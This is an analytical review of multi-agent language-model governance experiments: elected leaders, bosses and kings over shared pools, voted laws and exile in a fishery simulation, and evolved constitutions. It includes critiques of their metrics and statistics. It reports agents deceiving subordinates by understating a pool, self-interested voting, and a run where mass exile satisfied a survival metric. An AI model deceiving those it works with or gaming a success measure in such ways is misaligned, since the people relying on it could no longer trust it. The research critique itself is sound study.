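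They are also noisier than the published margins suggest. The average catch under GPT-4o's elected leaders has a published margin of ±1.4 tons, but the three results it averages have margins of ±15 to ±23. Combining those margins in the usual way gives about ±12, which is as large as the gap between elected and fixed leaders. Over all 640 runs, however, the difference in welfare was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

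### Votes and voices

Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the votes, and competitive ones often received none. The main exception was that individualistic candidates sometimes did well with Gemini's voters, particularly when agents were free to deceive.

Agents' influence in discussion did not match their election results. In groups with one candidate of each type, other agents referred to the prosocial candidate 82.6 times on average and to the competitive one 63.4 times, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the competitive-leaning groups, individualistic candidates had significantly higher eigenvector centrality than prosocial ones. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that self-interested agents lose elections but remain "influential outsiders". That phrase overstates the evidence, because a 30% gap in references may be real even if a test on a few dozen runs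 misses it, and being mentioned does not prove influence.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify what fixed leaders said in discussion. A leader's cooperative index is the share of its remarks in which cooperative reasons, such as fairness or reputation, outweigh self-interested ones. For GPT-4o, the index was about 0.71 for prosocial leaders and 0.36 for competitive ones. Competitive leaders used logical argument more than prosocial leaders did (70% of their persuasion, compared with 52%) and emotional appeals half as much. Labels from other language models mostly matched Gemini's, with a kappa of 0.85 for cooperation, but the researchers report no check against human coders.

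The index for prosocial leaders barely changed with permission to deceive, going from 0.71 to 0.72. Their groups' average catch fell from 221 to 197 tons, though the margins on those two figures overlap. Altruistic leaders sounded less cooperative when deception was allowed, and their index fell from 0.74 to 0.64, but their groups caught slightly more. How cooperative a leader sounds is therefore a poor guide to how permission to deceive will affect the catch.

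*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) also simulates elections, but its results cannot show whether they help. Although the study was designed to compare two electoral systems, all three configurations in its results table use the same one. Its index of power-seeking is based on the wording of speeches, bills and media reports, so it could fall because agents learned to phrase the same aims more politely.

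### A boss or a king

AgentElect's leaders can only advise. Borah gave one agent power over the resource in SovSim. Four copies of a model draw from a $120 pool, and each earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains. A run lasts up to twelve rounds, and the agents cannot talk.

In the boss game, three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same limit of $30. In the king game, three peasants choose first and the king may take everything they leave. A further version lets the king announce the size of the pool to the peasants, who cannot see it. Borah ran each game five times with each of eleven models. These are the averages over all eleven:

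| Rule | Survival rate | Survival time (rounds) | Total payoff ($) | E | Leader's share of what others left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | 95% | 11.7 | 894 | 1.00 | – |
| Boss | 65% | 9.5 | 712 | 0.95 | 32% |
| King | 27% | 5.0 | 340 | 0.85 | 57% |
| King who announces the pool | 13% | 3.7 | 249 | 0.71 | 70% |

All the measures agree here, so the ranking of the rules is unusually clear. In a pooled analysis of six of the models, survival time fell by 3.2 rounds under a boss and by 6.9 under a king (both p < 0.001). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because repeated runs of one model could be almost identical. For instance, all five of Llama-3.3-70B's king groups collapsed after two rounds with the same payoff.

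The averages also hide differences between models. Under a king, GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash kept the pool alive for twelve rounds in every run, while DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in three of five runs and o3 in two. The other seven models never did. The limit on extraction was decisive for GPT-5, Mistral-Large-3 and Gemma-3-27B, whose groups survived in every run under a boss and in none under a king.

An equal split is a more natural baseline for judging the fairness of the leader's share than zero. If all four agents take an equal part of the sustainable $60, the three subordinates take $45 and the leader takes $15 of the remaining $75, a share of 20%. GPT-4o's kings, at 30%, were only 10 percentage points above this baseline. The share also depends on how much the subordinates take. If they take $30 each, a leader who takes the same $15 has a share of 50%.

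Borah found a correlation of −0.86 between this share and survival time across the eleven models. Part of this correlation is built into the game, since a king who takes 100% ends the run in the same round. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable extraction in all 50 questions of a quiz about the game, but its king groups still collapsed in the first round, which suggests that ignorance of the game was not the main cause of collapse. Replacing the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral names made little difference for either of the two models tested.

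A king that empties the pool at once also harms itself. Suppose each peasant takes $15. If the king also takes $15, it earns $5 from its own extraction and $15 from the $60 that remains, or $20 in all, and the pool refills. If it takes all $75, it earns $25 but ends the game, gaining $5 and giving up eleven more rounds at $20 each. A purely selfish king would wait until the last round to empty the pool. GPT-4o's kings came close to this, taking modest amounts for eleven rounds and about $75 in the twelfth. One king's stated reason was that the final month needed no regeneration.

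This makes Borah's comparison with people less reassuring than it looks. Human kings in the original laboratory experiment took $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. But the people played only once, so they gave up money by showing restraint and had no future income to protect. GPT-4o had eleven rounds at stake, so its kings may have shown restraint because it was profitable.

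### Restraint that makes a group less equal

When a king takes everything the peasants leave, the group always earns $40 in total, a third of the $120 it extracted. How equally it is divided depends only on how much the peasants took before the king moved:

| Each peasant takes | King takes | Payoffs (king, then peasants) | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $120 | 40, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| $9 | $93 | 31, 3, 3, 3 | 0.48 |
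| $15 | $75 | 25, 5, 5, 5 | 0.63 |
| $27 | $39 | 13, 9, 9, 9 | 0.93 |
| $30 | $30 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1.00 |

These calculated rows fit several of the reported results. Gemma-3-27B's king groups earned $40 with an E of 0.475, matching the second row. The groups run by o4-mini lasted 1.2 rounds on average and had an E of 0.93, because their peasants grabbed nearly as much as their kings. An equality score would rank them far above Gemma's groups, whose peasants were less greedy.

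By the same arithmetic, a king can gain by understating the pool, because peasants who try to be responsible then take less and leave more for the king. Across the six models in the main comparison, kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, mostly by understating it. The instructions told kings that the announcement need not be true and warned peasants of this, so the figure measures how often kings used an option they were offered rather than spontaneous deceit. With Grok-4.1, groups under an announcing king earned $40 with an E of 0.25, the same as in the first row of the table, where the peasants take nothing and the king takes the whole pool.

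In the pooled analysis of those six models, letting the king make announcements significantly lowered equality, by 0.10, but its effect on survival time (0.7 rounds) could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Borah therefore describes misreporting as redistributive rather than destructive. However, most of those groups already collapsed early under an ordinary king, so their survival time could not fall much further. Groups of Gemini-3.1-Flash, which was outside that analysis, survived twelve rounds in every run under an ordinary king but only three when the king could make announcements.

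### Laws that bind everyone

Voted laws let a majority control what members may do, instead of letting a king control the resource. In GovSim-SelfGovern, Rehm's version of the fishery, each of the five agents can propose one law per round, and the environment enforces those that pass. An agent starves if its catch and savings fall short of the seven units it needs each round.

Rehm used three lakes to compare groups that could make laws with groups that could only talk. The abundant lake can yield 50 units a round, well above the 35 that five agents need. The second lake shrinks until its yield falls slightly below 35, so the group survives only if it saves during the early rounds. The third lake's yield drops to 28, enough for only four agents.

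The main outcome is survival without starvation, which requires that the run lasts twelve rounds and nobody starves. An agent that the group expels does not count as starved. Each row below covers 40 runs, five for each of eight models. The last three rows add one change at a time to voted laws on the poorest lake:

| Lake and rules | Survival without starvation | Runs with any survivor | Average survivors | E |
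|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant, talk only | 52.5% | 72.5% | 3.12 | 0.92 |
| Abundant, voted laws | 75.0% | 85.0% | 3.98 | 0.96 |
| Poorest, talk only | 0.0% | 20.0% | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Poorest, voted laws | 2.5% | 25.0% | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| With extended reasoning | 27.5% | 37.5% | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| With one agent passing laws alone | 15.0% | 27.5% | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| With a stocked treasury | 27.5% | 32.5% | 1.40 | 0.91 |

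On the abundant lake, voted laws seem to improve both welfare and equity, though neither result is secure. Survival without starvation rose by 22.5 percentage points, and the Gini coefficient of catches fell from 7.9% to 4.5%. Rehm paired runs that used the same model and random seed. In 12 pairs, only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3, only the group without them did. The p-value is 0.035, which would be significant if this were the only test.

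That result came from one of six tests, because Rehm tested two survival measures on three lakes. The more tests researchers run, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which raises it to 0.211. The fall in the Gini coefficient was not significant even without a correction. Much of the improvement in survival also came from one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 dropped from three to one.

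On the intermediate lake, 5% of runs succeeded with or without laws. On the poorest lake, voted laws produced one success in 40 runs. In that run, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent proposed a law that removed four of the five agents, including itself, and the law passed by three votes to two. Only one agent was left to fish, so nobody starved. The measure counts this as a full success, the same as a run in which all five agents survive.

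### Two routes to the same survival rate

Extended reasoning and a stocked treasury each raised survival without starvation on the poorest lake from 2.5% to 27.5% (eleven of 40 runs). The uncorrected p-values are 0.006 and 0.002, and both would stay below 0.05 after a Holm correction for the three changes tested. Despite the equal survival rates, the two changes led to very different outcomes in other respects.

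With extended reasoning, all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. With the treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members and fed them by redistributing what it held. Among runs that ended with anyone alive, an average of 2.2 agents survived with extended reasoning and 4.3 with the treasury.

However, the treasury also added food, so comparing the two routes does not isolate the effect of their rules. The treasury held 100 units at the start. After the lake shrank, five agents needed 7 units a round more than the lake could yield, or at most 84 over twelve rounds, so these groups had enough to feed everyone. They still had to pass a law to share out the reserve, and 29 of the 40 groups failed to avoid starvation.

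Catches were also less equal with extended reasoning (a Gini coefficient of 17.4%) than with the treasury (9.3%). The coefficient counts only what agents caught, so an agent that lives on payments from the treasury looks poor even if it has all it needs. Expulsion does affect the coefficient, because an expelled agent stops fishing. If four agents catch 7 units in each of twelve rounds and a fifth does the same until the group expels it, the Gini coefficient is 16% when the expulsion comes after two rounds and 9% when it comes after six.

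Early exile therefore looks worse on equality, although it may save the rest of the group. All seven runs that first removed someone in the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that first did so in round seven or later. Rehm warns that these numbers are small and that groups able to act early may have been healthier to begin with.

Letting one agent pass laws without a vote had a smaller effect, with six successes in 40 runs (p = 0.062, uncorrected). This "dictator" passed every exile law it wrote, but it enacted fewer laws per run (3.3) than ordinary majorities (3.7) or groups with extended reasoning (10.6). Unequal power was disastrous in SovSim but not here. The two experiments test different kinds of power, since the dictator controls which laws pass and cannot be expelled but has no special right to the fish.

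### Why agents vote against exile

Groups on the poorest lake often proposed laws that could have saved some of their members, and then voted them down. Over all three lakes, Rehm counted 2,171 proposals in ordinary groups with voted laws:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the victims named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
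| Exile that takes effect later, with nobody named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Self-interest is part of the explanation. Nearly all exile laws used a rule to specify whom to remove, such as the newest members, and the environment computed which agents the rule covered before the vote. On the poorest lake, agents without extended reasoning supported an exile law they had written 66% of the time if it would remove only other agents and 19% if it would remove them too. Many proposals were also harsher than necessary. Removing one agent would have been enough at the start, but 91 of the 118 laws with named victims would have removed at least two, and only one of those 91 passed. Niranjani and colleagues describe a similar reluctance to penalise fellow members in groups that vote on written rules.

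Rehm tested the effect of naming victims by taking one law from a finished run and presenting it to voters in different forms, much as other researchers replay a decision with a different message. Voters approved the law on 8.3% of ballots when it removed a named agent at once, and on 54.7% when the removal would come later and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the voters' written reasons mentioned the removal, so they had not overlooked it.

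Those percentages refer to individual ballots, and a majority rule magnifies the difference between them. If five voters decided independently, the law would pass about 59% of the time with an approval rate of 54.7% and about 0.5% of the time with a rate of 8.3%. Copies of one model tend to vote alike, so the pass rates in real groups would differ, but a modest change in individual opinion can still determine whether a regime has an exile law.

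In a separate experiment, a short note placed before the ballot changed the votes even more. With no note, 34% of agents under fatal scarcity approved their own removal. A note praising duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one advising self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. Telling voters that an expelled agent would not survive long lowered support for removing someone else by 10 percentage points, averaged over the three levels of scarcity. Requiring a documented violation and a prior warning lowered it by 28 points.

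Rehm also asked each voter whether the law raised any ethical concerns. The agents answered yes on more than 90% of ballots under every version of the note, so counting ethical concerns would have shown almost none of these differences in how they voted.

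## Written constitutions: imposed, evolved and voted

A constitution is only text in the agents' instructions, whereas Rehm's laws run as code. Kumar and colleagues imposed four constitutions on agents in a grid world and compared the results. Niranjani and colleagues compared imposed rules with rules that the agents proposed and voted on themselves. Both studies reduce each run to one number, the Stability Score, so their conclusions depend on how well that score measures a run.

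### The formula and its weights

The Stability Score is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C)

P is productivity, V is the share of agents alive at the end, and C is conflict. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the definitions of P and C depend on the game. In the grid world of Kumar and colleagues, P is the average completion of two building projects, and C is the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1.

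Under these weights, one death in a group of six lowers S by 0.05, as much as losing 10 percentage points of productivity. One attack or theft lowers S by 0.02, as much as losing 4 points of productivity, but after the tenth, attacks lower S only if they kill. Kumar and colleagues use welfare theory to defend the three terms. Productivity stands for the utilitarian aim of a large total, survival for Rawls's concern with the worst-off, and conflict for harm to others. They rejected total output as a measure because it would not penalise a group in which one agent works and the rest free-ride.

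### Four constitutions in a grid world

Six agents form two teams. One team needs 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other needs 120 of stone and 30 of gems for a market. Attacks kill their target 25% of the time, and thefts succeed 40% of the time. An "Overseer" removes the lowest depositor after every tenth turn of the 40-turn game, so an agent can save itself by working harder or by hurting a rival. Agents are tempted more by sabotage than by idleness, because depositing helps both the agent and its team.

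The adversarial constitution tells agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. A second constitution asks them to be helpful, harmless and honest, principles that Anthropic developed for single models. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a third in one attempt. The last came from 30 iterations of automated search. Kumar and colleagues ran each constitution ten times, with GPT-OSS-120B as every agent:

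| Constitution | P | V | C | S | Social actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 26% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 | 62.2% |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 | 54.7% |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 | 0.9% |

The adversarial groups' sum is about −0.07, which the formula replaces with zero. The other three scores all include 0.1 for survival, so nearly all the differences between them come from productivity. The evolved constitution's S is 123% higher than that of the helpful, harmless and honest one, but its productivity is about three times as high.

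The evolved constitution has seven rules in strict order of priority. The first requires an agent carrying anything its team needs to deposit it at once. Others require it to move towards the resource its team is shortest of, to broadcast only when it finds a tile with at least two needed units, and never to attack unless attacked. Kumar and colleagues argue that such rules work because each one specifies an action, whereas under "be helpful" the agent has to work out what would help. For example, one agent under the principles was holding wood its team needed, but spent its turn announcing that it was on its way to deposit it.

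The comparison with Claude's constitution is less fair than it looks. Kumar and colleagues write that Claude knew the objective, but in the prompt they print, they describe the game without mentioning S and say that there is no explicit winner. The search received the score of every candidate, so its 67% advantage shows the value of 30 rounds of feedback. How well a model would do in one attempt if it knew the formula is unknown.

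### Voted and evolved rules in three games

Niranjani and colleagues used the same kind of search and the same model for the agents, but also let some groups write their own rules. Every ten turns, these groups voted on up to two amendments from each agent without debating them first. Control groups had no constitution.

The researchers ran the three regimes in an 80-turn version of the grid world, in the six-player public goods game with punishment, and in a market where traders hold private stocks of goods and need particular ones. An Overseer removes an agent every ten turns in all three games. The average scores over ten runs were:

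| Game | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

Evolved rules did significantly better than both alternatives in the grid world and the public goods game. Voted rules beat no rules significantly only in the public goods game. In trading, no difference was significant. Niranjani and colleagues' explanation is that no general rule helps much in bargaining, because the right offer depends on what the other trader wants.

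The evolved public goods constitution has only three rules: players must contribute 10 tokens every round, spend one token on punishing a player who contributed less than 10 in the previous round, and announce every round that they will contribute 10. The voted constitutions are much longer and read more like government policy, with minimum contributions, percentage penalties, relief funds and review periods.

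Timing accounts for some of the gap between voted and evolved rules. Evolved rules apply from the first round, while a voting group plays without rules until its first vote. If a group played the first ten rounds of the public goods game like the groups with no rules, then adopted perfect rules at its first vote and followed them to the end, it would score about 0.43. More than two fifths of the gap would still remain.

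The near-tie in trading also hides two differences that roughly cancel in the score. Voting groups completed fewer of their goals (66%, against 71% without rules), but a smaller share of their offers was deceptive or rejected by the other trader. The tables give this share, C, as zero, but the published S and P values imply about 0.14 without rules, 0.05 with voted rules and 0.12 with evolved ones. It's debatable whether refusing an offer should count as conflict.

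### The multiplier test

The search produced the public goods constitution for a multiplier of 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues applied it unchanged at 1.0 and 0.75, where the group no longer gains from contributions. At 0.75 the evolved rules went from best to worst, because the agents kept contributing everything. At all three multipliers, voted rules scored higher than no rules. The researchers conclude that voting groups adapt their rules to the incentives.

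The scores need careful interpretation because the benchmark for P changes with the multiplier. The following recalculation uses the published definitions and tables and appears in neither paper. P is the average wealth of all six players divided by the wealth of a player who survives all 40 rounds with everyone contributing fully. At a multiplier of 1.5, that benchmark is 15 × 40 = 600 tokens. But the Overseer removes players after rounds 10, 20, 30 and 40, so the six play for 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 and 40 rounds, or 180 of a possible 240 player-rounds. P therefore can't exceed 0.75, even with full contribution. The survival of two of the six players adds 0.1 to S, which gives S a maximum of 0.475, compared with the 0.6 stated in the paper.

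The evolved groups' 0.472 is thus almost perfect. If nobody ever contributed or punished, P would be 0.5 and S would be 0.350, only 0.125 below full cooperation. The groups without rules averaged 0.336, less than they would have scored by doing nothing.

Multiplying P back by its benchmark gives the income of a living player per round, after the costs of punishment:

| Multiplier | Measure | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
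|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | S | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| | Income | 9.5 | 11.3 | 14.8 |
| 1.0 | S | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| | Income | 8.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| 0.75 | S | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |
| | Income | 8.4 | 8.8 | 7.5 |

Under the evolved rules, income halves from about 15 to 7.5 while S stays near 0.47. In the groups without rules, income falls while S rises by more than half. At any given multiplier, the three regimes rank in the same order by S as by income, so the finding that the evolved rules become the worst is sound. Comparisons of S between multipliers are unsound because, at 0.75, S measures wealth against a benchmark that players could beat by contributing nothing.

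Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) changed the score again in a sequel, *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*. They evolved separate constitutions for three cooperators and three free-riders, and both factions ended with an S near 0.78 at every multiplier from 1.2 to 3.0. This game has no eliminations, so V is always 1, and it now adds 0.3 to the score instead of 0.1. C now counts free-riding within a faction, and scores can fall below zero. The researchers warn against comparing these values with earlier ones. In another test, they report a score of 0.823, although their formula allows at most 0.8.

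### Survival, distribution and the weights

Survival (V) carries 30% of the weight, but it depends mostly on the Overseer, which removes four of six agents in a 40-turn run however they behave. V was the same for three of the four constitutions that Kumar and colleagues tested. It was lower only in the adversarial groups, whose members also killed one another.

In the 80-turn grid world, the same schedule removes everyone. There are eight reviews and only six agents, so the last agent is removed by turn 60 and the world is empty for at least 20 turns. V was zero in all 30 runs. The evolved rules still averaged 0.458, and the best run scored 0.500 because its agents finished both projects before the last of them died. Kumar and colleagues' success condition for the original game requires a living member of each team at the end, so the best run failed by that standard. Multiplying P, V and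 1 − C, as de Curtò and de Zarzà do with the parts of their own score, would give every run in the 80-turn grid world a zero.

The formula has no term for distribution either. If one player in the public goods game never contributes while the rest always do, at a multiplier of 1.5, the contributors are poorer, so the Overseer removes a contributor each time. The free-rider ends with 857.5 tokens, the first contributor removed has 125, and S is 0.447. S is also 0.447 if every player contributes about 7.8 tokens each round, so that all remaining players earn the same. Equality, calculated from all six players' returns, is 0.71 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, where it falls short of 1 only because removed players stop earning. Kumar and colleagues' criticism of total output applies to their own score, because P is the same whether six agents share the work or two do it all.

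Some of the agents legislated as if they cared about distribution. Fifteen of the 30 voted constitutions in Niranjani and colleagues' main comparison included redistribution, and one required payments when the Gini coefficient rose above 0.30. No code carried out these payments. Even if it had, a pure transfer would not have changed P, because average wealth would have stayed the same.

Kumar and colleagues tried 27 combinations of weights and found the same order with each: the evolved constitution first, the helpful, harmless and honest principles second, and the adversarial constitution last. No set of positive weights could reverse this order, because the evolved constitution is at least as good as the principles on all three components, and the principles beat the adversarial constitution on all three. Weights can change the order only when one constitution is better on some components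 and worse on others. Claude's constitution, which the test left out, produced more work than the principles but also some attacks. Even so, conflict would need more than twice the weight of productivity to change the order of those two.

A more basic problem is that nobody can rebuild P from the published description. According to the appendix, an agent gathers one unit per turn. A run contains at most 180 actions, so agents that only gathered would collect at most 180 units, yet completing 91% of both projects takes well over 200. Either a gather action collects several units or the projects are smaller than stated. The adversarial groups' 26% is also hard to reconcile with the appendix, which reports 0.3 deposits per agent and, for the same constitution at the start of the search, a productivity of 2%. The ranking probably still holds because the gaps are so large.

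### The missing punishment rule

Niranjani and colleagues report that no group proposed peer punishment in 30 voting runs, which they regard as their strongest qualitative finding. The search did find a peer punishment rule for the public goods game. They conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to adopt sanctions against its own members, and that this reluctance explains much of the difference in scores.

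The evidence for the absence is weakened by the fact that only ten of the 30 runs were public goods games, the only setting with a punish action. Traders have no similar action, and in the grid world the closest equivalent is attacking or stealing as a deterrent. Zero cases in ten runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in four.

The researchers' table also classifies adopted rules by keyword search and omits failed proposals. In Rehm's fishery, voters rejected nearly every law that named its exiles, so a table made this way would have given the impression that almost no one had thought of exile.

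The two methods also started with different information. The search prompt lists the punish action with its cost and effect. The prompts that asked agents to propose and vote on rules never mention it, though the same agents see it while playing. An agent that considers only what is in its prompt would more naturally think of "penalty for low contributors" than "spend a token on punishing them". Experience may matter too. In a 2006 experiment with people that *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) builds on, participants increasingly moved to a group with sanctions even when they had first preferred one without.

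What the agents did is more telling than what they wrote, and the published tables make it possible to work this out. At a multiplier of 1.0, contributions don't change total wealth, so punishment is the only action in the published rules that can push P below 0.75. P averaged 0.654 without rules and 0.731 with voted rules. Each token spent on punishing costs the group 4, which puts spending at about 58 and 11 tokens per run. Solving the formula for C gives the same two figures, although the tables state that C was zero in every run. With C known, the remaining change in wealth at the other two multipliers shows how much the players contributed:

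| Multiplier | Estimate per run | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Share of tokens contributed | 14% | 34% | 97% |
| | Tokens spent on punishing | 55 | 20 | 3 |
| 1.0 | Tokens spent on punishing | 58 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.75 | Share of tokens contributed | 1% | 35% | 99% |
| | Tokens spent on punishing | 72 | 16 | 1 |

Voting groups punished members even though they never wrote punishment into a rule, and groups with no rules punished the most. Reluctance to sanction fellow members therefore can't fully explain the absence of such a rule. Some of this punishment may have had nothing to do with norms, since the Overseer removes the poorest player and each token spent punishing a rival takes three from that rival.

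The estimates also suggest that voting groups did not adapt to the incentives. They contributed about a third of their tokens whether contributing created wealth or destroyed it. The groups with no rules adapted better, cutting their contributions from 14% to almost nothing when contributing destroyed wealth. Voting groups still came out ahead at 0.75 because they punished less. They lost about 65 tokens per run to punishment and 159 to pointless contributions, while the groups without rules lost 288 to punishment and 4 to contributions. Minimum contributions are a likely reason the voting groups kept contributing about a third, since 27 of the 30 constitutions in the main comparison set some kind of minimum.

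Under the evolved rules, agents rarely punished anyone, because hardly any of them contributed less than 10. The threat of punishment may have deterred them, since a free-rider gains only 7.5 tokens and loses 15 if all five other players obey the punishment rule. But the agents may also have simply obeyed the first rule. They contributed nearly everything even at 0.75, where doing so left the whole group worse off, which suggests a good deal of obedience. Rerunning the game without the punishment rule would separate the two explanations. Until someone does, it is doubtful that the voting groups scored lower because they lacked a punishment rule.

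### What a message costs

In their summary for general readers, Kumar and colleagues single out the finding that the best rules greatly reduce communication. Social actions fell from 62.2% of the total under the helpful, harmless and honest constitution to 0.9% under the evolved one. Their explanation is that agents who follow the same specific rules can predict one another and so don't need to talk.

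The size of the fall is uncertain. "Social" actions include giving resources to another agent as well as sending messages, so 62.2% is an upper limit on the communication share. In the appendix's breakdown by turn, social actions make up 42–45% for the same constitution. The fall is very large on either figure, but a simpler explanation for its benefit is that sending a message uses up an agent's turn in this grid world.

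Dividing project completion by the share of productive actions (gathering, depositing and moving towards resources) gives a rough test of coordination, since better coordination should make each productive action yield more. Each percentage point of productive actions yielded 1.20 points of completion under the principles, 1.38 under Claude's constitution and 1.08 under the evolved one. Agents under the evolved constitution completed no more per productive action than the others, but they took 3.4 times as many productive actions as agents under the principles. Better coordination may still have helped somewhat if resources became harder to find as agents used up the nearest ones, because that would have lowered the yield of each action.

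Talking is also only one way to waste a turn. The search log records these steps:

| Iteration | Social actions | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 33% | 31% | 0.254 |
| 18 | 25% | 83% | 0.517 |
| 23 | 0.4% | 95% | 0.577 |

Productivity rose by 52 points while social actions fell by only 8. It rose another 12 points when the agents nearly stopped talking. A separate search ended with 17% social actions and an S of 0.536, close to the best result. The adversarial groups also talked little, but they scored zero.

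In the games of Niranjani and colleagues, an agent can send a message and act in the same turn, and the search did not favour silence. The evolved trading rules require every agent to broadcast its needs each round, and the public goods rules require every agent to announce full contribution. If all agents make that announcement and send nothing else, the communication share is about 50%, and groups under these rules scored almost the maximum. The evolved rules for the grid world still discourage unnecessary broadcasts, but they are nearly word for word the rules from the earlier study, where broadcasting used up a turn.

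This doesn't prove that the broadcasts helped. The announcement has the lowest priority of the three public goods rules, and the agents might have contributed just as much without it. Useless messages carry no penalty in the search, so it could keep the announcement even if it had no effect. The finding that "less talk is better" therefore concerns a game in which agents give up work to talk.

Other experiments have found similar results. In *COOP²* (2026), teams play a survival game under a limit on real time, so discussion uses up time instead of turns. Communication through a central agent cut the score of three GPT-5.4 agents from 809 to 267, but raised that of six agents running the weaker GPT-5.4-mini from 87 to 142. The stronger model's independent plans were already good enough that waiting for the others mostly wasted time, while the weaker model had more to gain from communicating.

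Cooperation also depends on who can read the messages, which a message count would not show. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) reports that groups of language-model agents with no manager cooperated 59% of the time when they could not communicate and 92% with public messages. With private messages only, the average was 70%, and Gemini's groups fell from 55.5% to 31.5%, below their rate with no communication.

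A direct test of whether messaging lowers productivity by using up turns would be to repeat the grid world under the helpful, harmless and honest constitution, but let agents send one message per turn without giving up their action. If productivity rose from 30% towards 91%, the lost turns were the problem. If it barely changed, the problem would be the vague principles, which would also explain the constant messaging.

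## How far a comparison between regimes can be trusted

Two regimes can produce different results even if the difference in their rules has no effect. With only a few runs per regime, the results can differ by chance alone. Features of the experiment that people don't usually think of as rules, such as the choice of model, the wording of the goal or the number of agents, can also create a difference or hide a real effect.

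### What five runs can show

Studies commonly use five runs per condition, as Borah, Rehm and *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* did. In Borah's king game, GPT-4o's groups survived in all five runs, but in only three of five when the king could announce the size of the pool. Even if the announcements had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this uneven 44% of the time, given that groups survived in eight of the ten runs.

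A confidence interval gives the range of true survival rates that fit the data. The usual formula is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it breaks down for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. If k of n runs survive, its two ends are

[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

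| Runs that survive | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% |
| 1 of 5 | −15% to 55% | 4% to 62% |
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |

The usual confidence interval can include impossible values, and it has zero width when all runs agree. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also have zero width when all runs agree, which is why Rehm's tables give some survival times as 12.00 ± 0.00. If every true rate is equally likely, as in the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, the usual "95%" interval from five runs contains the true rate only 64% of the time.

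With five runs per regime, two survival rates must differ by at least 80 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test. An experimenter needs about 80 runs per regime to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 60% and 80%. These calculations assume independent runs, but Borah set the models' temperature to zero, which makes runs more alike.

Agreement between models can make up for few runs per model. In Borah's study, groups run by nine of the eleven models survived less often under a king than as equals, and none survived more often. If the king made no difference, all nine changes would go in the same direction in about one in 256 such comparisons.

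### Testing many measures

Groups run by o3 survived in 40% of runs under an ordinary king and 20% under a king who made announcements, but their payoff rose and their average survival time increased from 7.2 to 8.6 rounds. With only five runs under each king, all three changes could easily be due to chance, yet a researcher who chose the measure after seeing the results could report either harm or benefit.

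If nothing differs between the regimes, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 23% for five measures. Four regimes form six pairs, so comparing every pair on five measures takes 30 tests, and the chance rises to 79%. The true figure is lower when measures overlap, as total gain and efficiency do in GovSim.

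A small experiment may be unable to reach significance after the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. With five runs per regime, the most extreme result, in which every group survives under one rule and none survive under the other, has a p-value of 0.008. After correction, it stays below 0.05 only if the study makes at most six tests. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming their main test in advance. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) named its main test in advance and used the Holm correction as an additional check.

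### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

More runs don't help if the result depends on an arbitrary choice that stays the same in all of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Han and colleagues, two cooperators get a penalty of 2 each, two defectors get 6 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets 10. The researchers multiplied all these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. This resembles converting dollars into cents, and an agent that cares only about its penalties should play the same way each time. All five models changed their behaviour:

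| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

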